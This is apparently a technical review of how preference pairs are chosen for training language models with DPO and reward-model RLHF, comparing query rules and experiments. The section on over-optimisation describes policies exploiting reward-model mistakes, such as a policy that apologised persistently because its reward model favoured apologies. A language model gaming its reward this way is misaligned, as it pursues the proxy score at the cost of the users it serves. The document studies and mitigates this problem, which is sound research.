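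*Olmo 3* (2025) applies this idea. Imitating the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had begun to make the Olmo model worse. Its developers got a useful signal from the same Qwen outputs by pairing them with deliberately worse responses and training with DPO.

Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models of different sizes. The gains grew as the average gap between preferred and rejected responses rose to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. In the ActiveUltraFeedback datasets, the two disappointing rules both fall below that point, with gaps of 0.27 for double Thompson sampling and 0.51 for infomax, while random pairs have a gap of 0.96.

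Only two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse than the starting model. In both, a 72-billion-parameter model generated the preferred responses and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model generated the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that both responses in each pair were so far above the policy's level that lowering the probability of the rejected one suppressed good behaviour. The pairs chosen by double Thompson sampling look similar.

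### Pairing the likely best with the likely worst

Melikidze and colleagues turned the hypothesis into two query rules. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS) works like this:

1. For each response, draw a random reward between its lower and upper bounds, and take the response with the highest draw.
2. Draw again for every response, and take the one with the lowest draw.
3. If both steps return the same response, repeat the second step.

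*DeltaUCB* deterministically picks the pair of responses with the highest optimistic preference probability. In practice, these are the response with the highest upper bound and the one with the lowest lower bound.

In the blue-sky example, with bounds one standard deviation either side of the mean, DRTS always compares a clear explanation with a muddled one. The clear one is A about 60% of the time and B otherwise. DeltaUCB compares A with C or D. These comparisons are good for training a policy, even though they are poor queries for choosing a response, worth 0.004 or less in the earlier calculation.

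The next table adds two simpler rules that also create wide gaps. MaxMin uses the judge's scores for all 30 responses to pair the best with the worst. DeltaQwen needs no annotation because it always labels the response from Qwen 3's 32-billion-parameter model as better than the one from its 0.6-billion-parameter model.

| Query rule | Responses judged per prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
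|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The average response in a DRTS pair scores 3.36, slightly below infomax's 3.41. DRTS therefore selects poor responses as much as infomax does, but it pairs each one with a good response for contrast, while infomax pairs poor responses with each other to score them more precisely.

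Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB also outperformed policies trained on 60,000 pairs from random selection or double Thompson sampling. DRTS and DeltaUCB reduce the number of labels needed but not the computation, because all 30 models still have to answer each prompt.

DeltaQwen had the largest policy gain without a single query, which raises the question of how much the labels contribute. The answers to DRTS queries are also largely predictable. In the blue-sky example, a rater would choose A over C about 97% of the time, so the answer carries at most 0.19 bits of information. Most of the benefit for DPO may come from choosing which responses to pair, with the judge only confirming what the ensemble already predicts. Melikidze and colleagues do not report a version of DRTS that skips the judge and labels pairs with the ensemble's predictions, which would test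 this directly.

DeltaQwen's pairs were much worse than random ones for training the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues blame the pairs' lack of variety, since every comparison involves the same two models. A reward model could do well on such data by learning to recognise the larger model's style. DeltaQwen's success with policies may not generalise to other models either. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used pairs from the same two Qwen models to train a different small model, which improved by 0.17 percentage points on average, compared with 3.18 when trained on a mixed preference dataset.

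Wide quality gaps between paired responses can also leave a reward model with too little data on some kinds of comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that picking the best of more candidates makes each comparison clearer but leaves fewer comparisons between middling responses. The best of 30 independent draws comes from the top tenth of the distribution about 96% of the time. They recommend many candidates when labels are scarce and fewer when labels are plentiful. The ActiveUltraFeedback results fit this loosely. On the largest collection (272,000 prompts), random pairs did about as well for the reward model as DRTS (0.360 and 0.348), though DeltaUCB still led with 0.383.

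### How secure the gains are

The scores in the tables come from tuned settings. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS averaged a policy gain of 0.114 and DeltaUCB 0.101, both more than double the gain from random pairs. The reward-model gains fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from random pairs. DRTS's reward-model score also had a standard deviation of 0.025 across the seeds, larger than the 0.02 that counts as meaningful. The evidence that wide gaps help is therefore much stronger for the DPO policy than for the reward model.

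The best settings for DRTS and DeltaUCB also differed between the two tests, so a developer who uses a single set of labels to train both a policy and a reward model may not get both of the scores that the table lists for a rule.

AlpacaEval 2 contributes about half of DRTS's average policy gain. DRTS still gains 0.083 on the other three tests, compared with 0.036 for random pairs, 0.019 for double Thompson sampling and 0.016 for infomax. DeltaQwen gains 0.077 on those three, so its lead over DRTS depends on AlpacaEval 2.

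### How much the rejected response matters

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred response matters most and the quality of the rejected one much less, which seems to contradict all this. They used the same Tülu 3 starting model and sorted five responses to each prompt into quality tiers. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, raising the preferred response from the low tier to the best lifted the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best, changing the rejected response from the worst to a high-tier one lowered the score only from 36.5% to 33.6%.

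But the quality of the preferred responses can't explain why double Thompson sampling did so badly, because its preferred responses scored slightly higher than those of DRTS. Pan and colleagues' formula suggests that both results could hold because a policy needs some contrast to learn anything, but once the contrast is clear, a better preferred response helps more than a worse rejected one. Their high-tier rejected responses probably still left enough contrast, while two near-perfect answers did not. Infomax had both a narrow gap and mediocre preferred responses.

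The choice of rejected response can matter even when the preferred response is already clearly better. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code, using the same correct solutions as the preferred responses throughout. The rejected solutions each failed at least one test and came either from a model the same size as the one being trained or from a much smaller one. As the share of rejected solutions from a one-billion-parameter Llama model rose from zero to 100%, the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on them rose from 59.7% to 63.3%.

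Their explanation is that a capable model's failures are often near misses. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A near miss might work on most lists but return zero if every number is negative. Most of that program is correct, so it contrasts little with a correct solution. A program that returns the smallest number differs from a correct solution in the way that matters. However, random gibberish of the same length added little, so the rejected response has to resemble a real attempt at the task.

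A worse rejected response isn't always better, though. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that the most useful rejected response for DPO is about two standard deviations below the average reward for the prompt. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of 30 responses is about that far below on average. This may be why MaxMin and DRTS could pick from the bottom of this pool without obvious harm. Doing the same with hundreds of candidates might be harmful, because the worst response would usually be further below the average.

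### Other ways to train the policy

The ranking changes with other training methods. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) aims for a fixed gap in implicit reward between the two responses in each pair, whereas DPO always favours a larger gap. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per word fragment and drops the comparison with the starting model. The table shows average policy gains on the same four tests.

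| Query rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| MaxMin | 0.111 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |

DRTS stays at or near the top under all three training methods, but its lead over random pairs shrinks from 0.081 under DPO to 0.035 under IPO and 0.015 under SimPO. Repeated runs of IPO and SimPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs varied by 0.011 and 0.015, so the SimPO lead could be due to chance. DeltaQwen scores below random pairs under both IPO and SimPO. Double Thompson sampling matches random pairs under IPO, so pairing two strong answers isn't always useless.

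Much of that recovery comes from AlpacaEval 2. On the other three tests, double Thompson sampling gains an average of 0.012 under IPO and loses 0.041 under SimPO, while DRTS gains 0.064 and 0.070. The policy trained on pairs of strong answers learned to score higher with the judge but became worse at following precise instructions, losing 0.147 on the test of that skill under SimPO.

Infomax's policy collapsed under IPO, and its score on maths problems fell from 0.758 to about 0.001. The IPO runs penalised drift from the starting model much less than the DPO runs did, and SimPO has no such penalty. With less of a penalty, a policy might learn more from small differences between strong answers, but one trained on infomax's pairs could also drift far towards mediocre answers.

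### Removing the weak models

Melikidze and colleagues tested the need for contrast most directly by changing the candidate pool while keeping the query rule fixed. They ran DRTS with four sets of models and trained a DPO policy on each resulting dataset.

| Models in the pool | Policy gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.112 |
| 15 largest | 0.017 |
| 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 0.090 |

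With only the 15 largest models, all of at least 27 billion parameters, DRTS did no better than infomax or double Thompson sampling had done with the full pool. The response it picked as likely worst was now usually a good one. With only the 15 smallest models, none above 23 billion parameters, the gain was more than four times as large, and larger than random pairs from all 30 models had produced. The mixed pool of ten models kept 80% of the full pool's gain with a third as many responses.

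## Why a more accurate reward model need not train a better policy

In the ActiveUltraFeedback comparison, the query rules that produced the best reward models did not always produce the best policies, but DPO trained those policies without using the reward models. A more accurate reward model can also fail to produce a better policy when the policy learns from its scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can improve very slowly even when its reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly.

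Researchers usually test a reward model by its *accuracy* in ranking labelled pairs, which depends only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, because each update makes a response more or less likely according to how far its score is from the policy's average. If all the policy's responses score almost the same, the update changes the policy very little. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores by the *reward variance*, which is the variance across the policy's own responses to a prompt.

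### A perfect ranking that trains slowly

In this invented example, a policy writes four responses equally often, and two reward models score them.

| Response | True reward | Accurate model | Spread-out model |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 0.03 | 2 |
| X | 2 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0.00 | 1 |

The accurate model ranks all six pairs correctly, while the spread-out model reverses W-X and Y-Z. But the spread-out model's reward variance is 1.25, compared with 0.000125 for the accurate model. If the policy has one adjustable number for each response, its average true reward initially rises 60 times as fast under the spread-out model. With enough training and no penalty for drift, the accurate model does better, because it leads the policy to W while the spread-out model leads it to X.

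The accurate model's scores might still vary widely on responses other than this policy's. For example, the model might score fluent answers several points above gibberish but score all of this policy's fluent answers within a few hundredths of a point of each other.

This problem does not affect best-of-N, which uses only the order in which the reward model ranks responses. Given all four responses, the accurate model picks W at once, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. The best-of-100 test in the 2024 DeepMind experiment therefore could not have revealed the problem.

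Their main theorem gives a minimum training time for any fixed improvement in reward:

training time ≥ constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

Making the variance a thousand times smaller raises this minimum tenfold. The theorem covers ordinary language models, but it assumes exact updates in infinitely small steps. High variance also doesn't guarantee that the policy improves.

A second theorem covers policies with a separate adjustable number for each response. If there are 1,000 possible responses, a reward model that ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly can train such a policy quickly, while a perfectly accurate one can take arbitrarily long. The inaccurate model can do this if it scores one good response far above all the others and the policy already writes that response sometimes.

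### Six reward models for one policy

Razin and colleagues tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model. They trained five reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback, varying the share of prompts whose labelled pair came from the policy itself. The other prompts kept their original responses from other models. A separate, high-quality reward model simulated the rater and defined the true reward. The researchers also built a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between the responses' true rewards without changing their order, then put all six on a common scale.

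| Labelled pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These figures are rough, because they come from only six reward models, one of them artificial. In the first couple of passes, even training on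 the uncompressed true reward, which had a variance of 0.256, raised the true reward less than training on a learned reward model did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

The first five rows matter most for choosing queries. Labelling the policy's own responses doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on those responses by seven percentage points, but lowered accuracy on other models' responses by 13 points. Among the learned models, a developer who relied on the last column would choose the one trained on none of the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one, which were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's, trained policies poorly.

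The best reward model also depends on the policy. In another test with four public reward models and several language models, no reward model was best for every policy. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training on it raised the reward it assigned the most. But it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

### Why rescaling the scores is not enough

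Multiplying every score by 100 would make the variance 10,000 times larger, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling did not change their results. A real update relies on a small sample of responses, and rescaling amplifies the sample's noise along with its signal.

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, automatically rescales the scores for each prompt by dividing them by their standard deviation. A derivation in *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the minimum noise in the update then grows in inverse proportion to the reward variance. Suppose each score in the example above has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Real differences would make up only 24% of the variance in the accurate model's scores, compared with over 99.9% for the spread-out model. Dividing all of a model's scores by the same number would not change these shares.

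*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that, with a noisy Bradley-Terry reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the policy's responses. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse but free of noise. A reward model therefore has to learn real distinctions between the policy's responses, which requires suitable queries.

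### Pairs that serve the policy's objective

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model also gives some errors less weight than the policy's objective does. Suppose the model underestimates the reward gap between two responses by 0.1. If the estimated gap is 0, the predicted preference probability is off by about 2.5 percentage points. If the estimated gap is 3, it is off by only about 0.45 points, because the probability changes more slowly with the gap there. The fit therefore gives the first error about 5.5 times as much weight. The policy's true objective, average reward minus the penalty for drift, gives both errors the same weight if the policy writes the two pairs equally often.

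Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, correct for this by changing how often raters see each kind of pair. To cancel the effect of the curve, the frequency of a pair should be its natural frequency under the policy divided by the slope of the curve at the estimated gap:

1 / slope = 2 + exp(gap) + exp(−gap)

The 2 comes from drawing both responses from the current policy. The two exponentials come from drawing one response from an optimistic version of the policy and the other from a pessimistic version. The optimistic version multiplies each response's probability by exp(r), and the pessimistic version divides it by exp(r). Here r is the implicit reward that DPO infers from the policy. Mixing the two kinds of pair in the right proportion makes the weights match.

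Feng and colleagues prove that a training step on these pairs then points in the same direction as a step that directly improves the true objective, apart from a second-order error. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry raters. It also approximates the curve with a tangent line, so the two directions match best when the estimated gaps are close to the true ones.

The PILAF paper also analyses the case of very many labels, assuming that some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly. The remaining errors are then smallest in the directions that affect the objective most. The paper's general formula implies that an answer is most informative when the two responses are close in quality but would push the parameters in very different directions. PILAF nevertheless shows raters more pairs that differ widely in quality than ordinary sampling does, and the number of these pairs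 makes up for how little each answer reveals.

The practical version uses ordinary pairs half the time. The other half of the time, it pairs an optimistic response with a pessimistic one, generating both by adjusting the policy's score for each possible next token. The optimistic adjustment amplifies the changes training has made to the starting model, and the pessimistic one partly reverses them. This takes about 50% more computation than ordinary sampling but needs no ensemble or extra labels.

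Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, using a reward model as the rater. They collected new labels in large rounds in one setting and at every training step in the other. Higher values in the table are better.

| How the pair is chosen | Reward, large rounds | Objective, large rounds | Reward, every step | Objective, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary responses | −10.16 | −13.68 | −4.96 | −7.11 |
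| Highest and lowest implicit reward of eight | −10.13 | −13.37 | −5.54 | −6.77 |
| One from the policy, one from the starting model | −10.51 | −12.80 | −6.42 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | −12.30 | −4.88 | −6.42 |

PILAF had the highest reward and objective in both settings. (The −8.96 seems to be an error, since the listed reward and drift give −8.07, which is still the lowest score in its column.) With large rounds, PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training, which would save around 40% of the labels. With labels at every step, its reward was only slightly higher than that of ordinary pairs, but it drifted much less (15.4 against 21.5). It also recovered better from a starting policy that had overfitted to old data.

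The method in the second row resembles DRTS, which pairs the likely best response with the likely worst. It improved on ordinary pairs in both settings, but less than PILAF did, so the widest contrast is not always the best. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, and the comparison did not include infomax or double Thompson sampling.

### The case for ranking every pair correctly

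Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim for accuracy. They try to predict the preferred response in every pair of a fixed collection, using as few labels as possible. A model that only identifies the best response falls short of this goal, since it may still rank the second and third incorrectly.

Many existing methods query the pair whose reward gap has the widest confidence interval. Zhao and Jun point out that a wide interval does no harm if it lies entirely on one side of zero, because the order is already clear. Their simpler rule therefore queries the pair with the most *remaining uncertainty*:

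remaining uncertainty = half the width of the interval − size of the estimated gap

In the blue-sky example, with intervals of two standard deviations either side, the remaining uncertainty is 2.83 for C-D, 1.31 for A-B and −1.76 for A-C. The rule therefore picks C-D, the two muddled explanations, as infomax does. Infomax measures uncertainty in the preference probability, which already depends on the position of the gap, so this criticism of older methods applies less to it.

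A second algorithm comes with a guarantee. It divides the labels among the pairs to minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of this ratio:

variance of the estimated gap / (true gap)²

The true gaps are unknown, so the algorithm works in rounds. In each round it estimates the gaps, drops pairs whose order is clear, and halves the threshold for a clear gap. The final reward model ranks every pair in the collection correctly with a probability the user sets, such as 95%. Zhao and Jun prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any equally reliable method needs. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the main term in their algorithm's label count is at most about 2.8 times the matching term in that bound if no true gap exceeds 3, and at most about 19 times if gaps can reach 5.

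The simpler rule can save many labels. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. The simpler rule needs on the order of 200 labels, while a method that chooses queries only by interval width needs on the order of 10,000, because it keeps querying all the pairs equally until the hardest one is resolved.

Both results assume Bradley-Terry raters, no exact ties, and a true reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The algorithm with the guarantee must collect a second set of labels at the end, because the proof does not cover a final model that uses labels whose selection depended on earlier answers.

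In tests on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, the simpler rule was consistently more accurate than five other methods over 50 runs. It also picked better responses in a best-of-8 test with two simulated judges, although some of the differences could be due to chance. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy, and they leave open how a reward model's performance affects the policy trained on it.

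Their goal can use many labels on pairs that matter little to a policy. A pair with a gap of 0.1 needs about 80 times as many labels as an unrelated pair with a gap of 1, but ranking the closer pair wrongly loses at most 0.1 of reward. The guarantee also covers only the order of the scores, so the accurate model in the first example would satisfy it.

Labeling poor responses is more useful when the reward model will do more than train one policy. A developer comparing two weak language models needs to know which muddled explanation is less bad, even if no user will see either. A reward model that many policies will share must score responses from all of them, including policies that do not exist yet. A narrowly trained reward model may fail on those new policies' responses. Broad accuracy does not guarantee enough reward variance to train each new policy, but without broad accuracy, the variance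 may reflect the reward model's errors.

### When training finds the reward model's mistakes

Even a reward model made for a single policy needs to handle some range of responses, because training changes what the policy writes. Lambert describes *over-optimisation* as training in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the actual quality eventually falls. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, so the policy apologised persistently and training collapsed.

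A reward model's mistake can be too rare to affect its accuracy on the initial policy's responses and still make the trained policy much worse. Suppose one in 10,000 of the initial policy's responses has a true reward of −2 but gets a score of 4 from the reward model, while all the others have a true reward and a score of 2. Under the formula for the optimal policy, the bad responses are still below 0.1% of the total when the drift penalty β is 1. At β = 0.2 they make up 69%, and the average true reward falls from 2 to about −0.8. Best-of-100 sampling would return a bad response for about 1% of prompts, and best-of-10,000 for 63%.

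Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out which reward model errors matter most. They rank responses by true quality from 0 to 1 and assume that the reward model's scores are a rearrangement of those ranks. The trained policy weights each response by exp(score/β), so errors among high-scoring responses affect its average quality most. They conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from the reward model failing to tell excellent responses from merely great ones.

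The first three rows below come from applying their formula with β = 0.02. The last row adds a different mistake. The policy moves equally far from the starting model in every case.

| Reward model's mistake | Pairs ranked wrongly | Average quality rank after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.98 |
| Worst 10% in reverse order | 1% | 0.98 |
| Best 10% in reverse order | 1% | 0.92 |
| Worst 1% scored above everything else | 2% | 0.60 |

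Reversing the order of the worst responses does no measurable harm, which supports the complaint that infomax wastes labels on C and D. But if the reward model scores a few terrible responses as the best, that does far more harm than any confusion among the good ones, because a response's weight depends on the score the model gives it, even when that score is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether comparing better responses helps train a better policy. A language model compared two responses and used the differences to improve a list of grading criteria, which then served as the reward. Policies trained with these criteria won 36.8% of the time against a stronger model when the two responses were great, and 33.5% when they were only good. Using four pairs of great and varied responses raised the win rate to 39.7%.

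### How little is enough to know about poor responses

To guard against over-optimisation, the reward model must at least score each kind of poor response that training might produce below the good ones, but it doesn't need to identify the worst. Comparing C with A directly tests whether C belongs below the good responses, whereas comparing C with D helps little. The comparison with A does almost nothing to help choose among the current responses, but it protects against a mistake that later training could exploit.

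Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of protection in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They found that leading reward models gave high scores to some plainly poor responses, such as text without punctuation. They then added about 1,000 unfamiliar poor responses to a reward model's training data, pairing each with an ordinary response and marking the poor one as rejected. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The reward model's benchmark accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so an accuracy test would have shown almost none of the benefit.

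These pairs needed no human labels, because the method assumes that the unfamiliar response is worse. The whole process took about three times the computation of ordinary RLHF. Adding many more such pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit. Policies trained on hardened reward models drifted less and did better with a simulated judge, but medium and strong hardening did not differ significantly.

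Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between two reward models indicates poor quality. Disagreement had almost no correlation with true quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the deliberately unfamiliar ones, so extreme disagreement can help find responses that need a low score. It doesn't reveal mistakes that both models share. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, wrong answer to a maths problem that a reward model scored higher than 99.8% of all responses. A separate measure of unfamiliarity flagged it, so a system can sometimes avoid such a response without asking a person about it.

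A developer can also wait until the policy starts to write a new kind of response and ask about it then. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of labelling the latest policy's responses, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round. Training each new reward model on the labels from all the rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones, so old labels can remain useful even after the policy has stopped writing those kinds of responses. For most versions of the method, the gains faded after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

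## When the candidates come from the current policy: two experiments of 2026

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of labelling and retraining, whereas Asghari and colleagues (2026) started a new round after every 64 queries, so their raters always compared responses from a nearly up-to-date policy. They chose queries by infomax, even though their group had warned about it in the 2024 Google DeepMind experiment, and needed less than a tenth as many labels as conventional training. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the candidates also came from the current policy, but the active rule did no better than random pairs.

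### Sixty-four queries at a time

Asghari and colleagues used Gemma, a Google language model, in a version with about nine billion parameters. The prompts came from a set of about 200,000, and a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices simulated the rater. The loop works like this:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, an ensemble of 100 reward functions predicts the preference probability for all 120 possible pairs.
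3. The simulated rater compares the pair whose predictions have the largest variance.
4. The 64 answers update the reward model and the ensemble.
5. The reward model scores the policy's responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy before the next batch.

At this rate, 20,000 labels take about 310 rounds and 320,000 generated responses.

Each member of the ensemble adds two small networks to the main reward model. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the labels. On familiar kinds of response, the trained network learns to compensate for the random one, so the members' predictions agree, but on unfamiliar kinds the random networks make them differ. The 100 members together add less than 5% to the reward model's size. Only the main reward model trains the policy, so the ensemble just affects which pairs the rater sees.

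Asghari and colleagues call their rule "information-directed exploration", which is easy to confuse with Russo and Van Roy's information-directed sampling, especially as Van Roy worked on both. The 2026 rule is infomax, since it maximises the variance of the preference probability. Unlike the older method, it has no term for regret or for the best option.

Two of the published pairs illustrate the rule. The prompt asks whether a comment about the water in lettuce and melons is positive or negative, and asks for no reasons. The pair with the least uncertain preference is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most uncertain preference is "positive" and "Neutral." A rater's choice between them helps settle whether people prefer an answer that keeps to the two options or one that may fit the comment better.

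Near-duplicates like the first pair are common when one policy writes all the candidates. Suppose the policy answers "positive" 90% of the time and "neutral" otherwise. Two random responses differ only 18% of the time, but a set of 16 contains both answers 81% of the time. Infomax can find a pair that differs, so it can save labels even when no response in the pool is bad.

### A small push upwards

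Updating a policy this often can make it suddenly get worse, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". To counter this, they add a small positive constant, the *affirmative nudge*, to every reinforcement signal. The sign of the signal determines whether an update makes a response more or less likely.

Suppose two responses receive signals of +0.20 and −0.20. Adding a nudge of 0.05 to each makes them +0.25 and −0.15. The gap is still 0.40, so the policy learns which response is better, but the update now raises the better response's probability more strongly than it lowers the worse one's.

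The constant has no effect on an exact update, which averages over everything the policy might write, because probabilities must sum to 1 and cannot all rise together. A real update uses only a sample. Lowering the probability of a sampled response moves that probability to responses nobody has scored, including nonsense. The constant probably helps by keeping more of the probability on text that the policy already writes.

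### Where the tenfold saving comes from

The main measure is the win rate against the policy before RLHF. Offline RLHF, which trains on a fixed set of labels, needed more than 200,000 labels to match the win rate that the new method reached with 20,000. At a dollar a label, the new method would save about $180,000.

This saving comes from two changes, continual policy updates and the choice of queries. Asghari and colleagues also tested periodic RLHF, which updates in larger rounds, and a plain online version without infomax. Both did much better than offline RLHF. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the experiment, notes that both still fell short of the full method. So frequent updating accounts for part of the tenfold saving, and the effect of infomax is seen by comparing the full method with plain online RLHF.

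Even that comparison changes slightly more than the queries. The infomax version also replaces the reward model's single output layer with a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which might improve its scores by itself. A run with the larger network and random pairs would show how much the network alone improves them.

Asghari and colleagues illustrate the gain with a maths problem that asks how far a person walked at 10 km/h, if walking at 14 km/h would have taken them 20 km further. The policy from offline RLHF set up the right equations for the distance d, but then subtracted d from 7d/5 and got 3d/5 instead of 2d/5. It therefore arrived at 33.33 km and concluded that none of the four options was correct. The policy trained with infomax divided 20 km by the difference in speed, got five hours, and correctly answered 50 km. The researchers chose this example because it was simple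 and extreme, so it doesn't show how often such errors disappeared.

The experiment's most quoted figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted this curve to each method's win rate after n labels:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here a is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and b determines how fast the remaining losses shrink. The fitted curves predict that a million labels with the new method would match a billion with offline RLHF. This prediction extrapolates the new method's curve from 20,000 labels to 50 times as many, and the offline curve from 200,000 labels to 5,000 times as many.

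The measured and predicted savings can both hold only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If it were 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also lets both win rates approach 100%, but every curve in the 2024 experiment levelled off well before that. The Weekly Salt calls the result solid within the simulator but doubts that the same curve would hold for real annotators or stronger starting models. The tenfold saving is the more reliable figure, though it too comes from a single simulated rater.

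### Why infomax may do less harm here

In the 2024 experiment, Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model frozen, so it wrote the same proportion of poor responses in the last round as in the first. A policy that learns from each batch gradually stops writing most poor responses, so infomax has fewer of them to select.

The effect can be large. Infomax can pair two muddled explanations only if the pool contains at least two. The table shows how often the pool would contain at least two if each response were muddled independently with the given probability.

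| Share of responses that are muddled | 16 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 19% | 96% |
| 1% | 1% | 26% |

As a policy improves, it moves down the table, while a frozen model stays in one row. The smaller pool also helps, because rare failures seldom appear twice among 16 responses. So even a rule that always chose to compare two muddled explanations would soon have few chances to do so. Infomax doesn't itself look for relevant queries, but the changing pool keeps them relevant, much as recent clips did for the robots that had learned to walk.

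The poor responses that remain also matter more than they did in the blue-sky example, where best-of-N discarded C and D, so no user would have seen them. A policy that writes a single response has no such filter, so if it writes C one time in ten, one user in ten gets C. Reinforcement learning also needs a score for C to make C rarer, though comparing C with D is still not the best way to learn that score.

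This explanation is an inference. Asghari and colleagues did not compare infomax with double Thompson sampling, and they did not run infomax with a frozen policy. They also changed other things that could have helped infomax. The 2024 reward model used a small network on top of fixed features, with an ensemble of ten, while the 2026 version trains the whole nine-billion-parameter model and uses an ensemble of 100. Better uncertainty estimates would make infomax less likely to select strange responses, and picking the largest of 120 estimates exaggerates errors less than picking the largest of 4,950.

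Some support comes from the summarisation test by Liu and colleagues, where the candidates also came from the current policy and infomax beat double Thompson sampling.

An on-policy pool contains only responses that the policy writes. If the excellent explanation in an unusual format has a probability of one in 10,000, it appears among 16 candidates about once in 625 prompts, and infomax must then select it. Sixteen samples from one policy are also less varied than responses from the 30 models in ActiveUltraFeedback.

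### Random pairs as a serious competitor

Oh and colleagues asked whether active selection is worth the effort when the policy already supplies fresh candidates. They first trained four language models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, for one pass on responses that people or AI judges had preferred. They then trained the models with online DPO, in which the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a judge labels the selected pairs, and DPO updates the policy.

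The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each. Training ran for 625 steps in batches of 64 pairs, with four updates per sample. That is 10,000 labels if the 625 steps include the repeated updates, or 40,000 if they don't. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a deliberately weak reward model, to three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.

The active rule, Active Preference Learning (APL), has two stages. It first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, estimated from M sampled responses:

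entropy ≈ −(1/M) × sum of log(probability of each response)

From those prompts, it takes the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward, which measures how much training has raised or lowered each response's probability.

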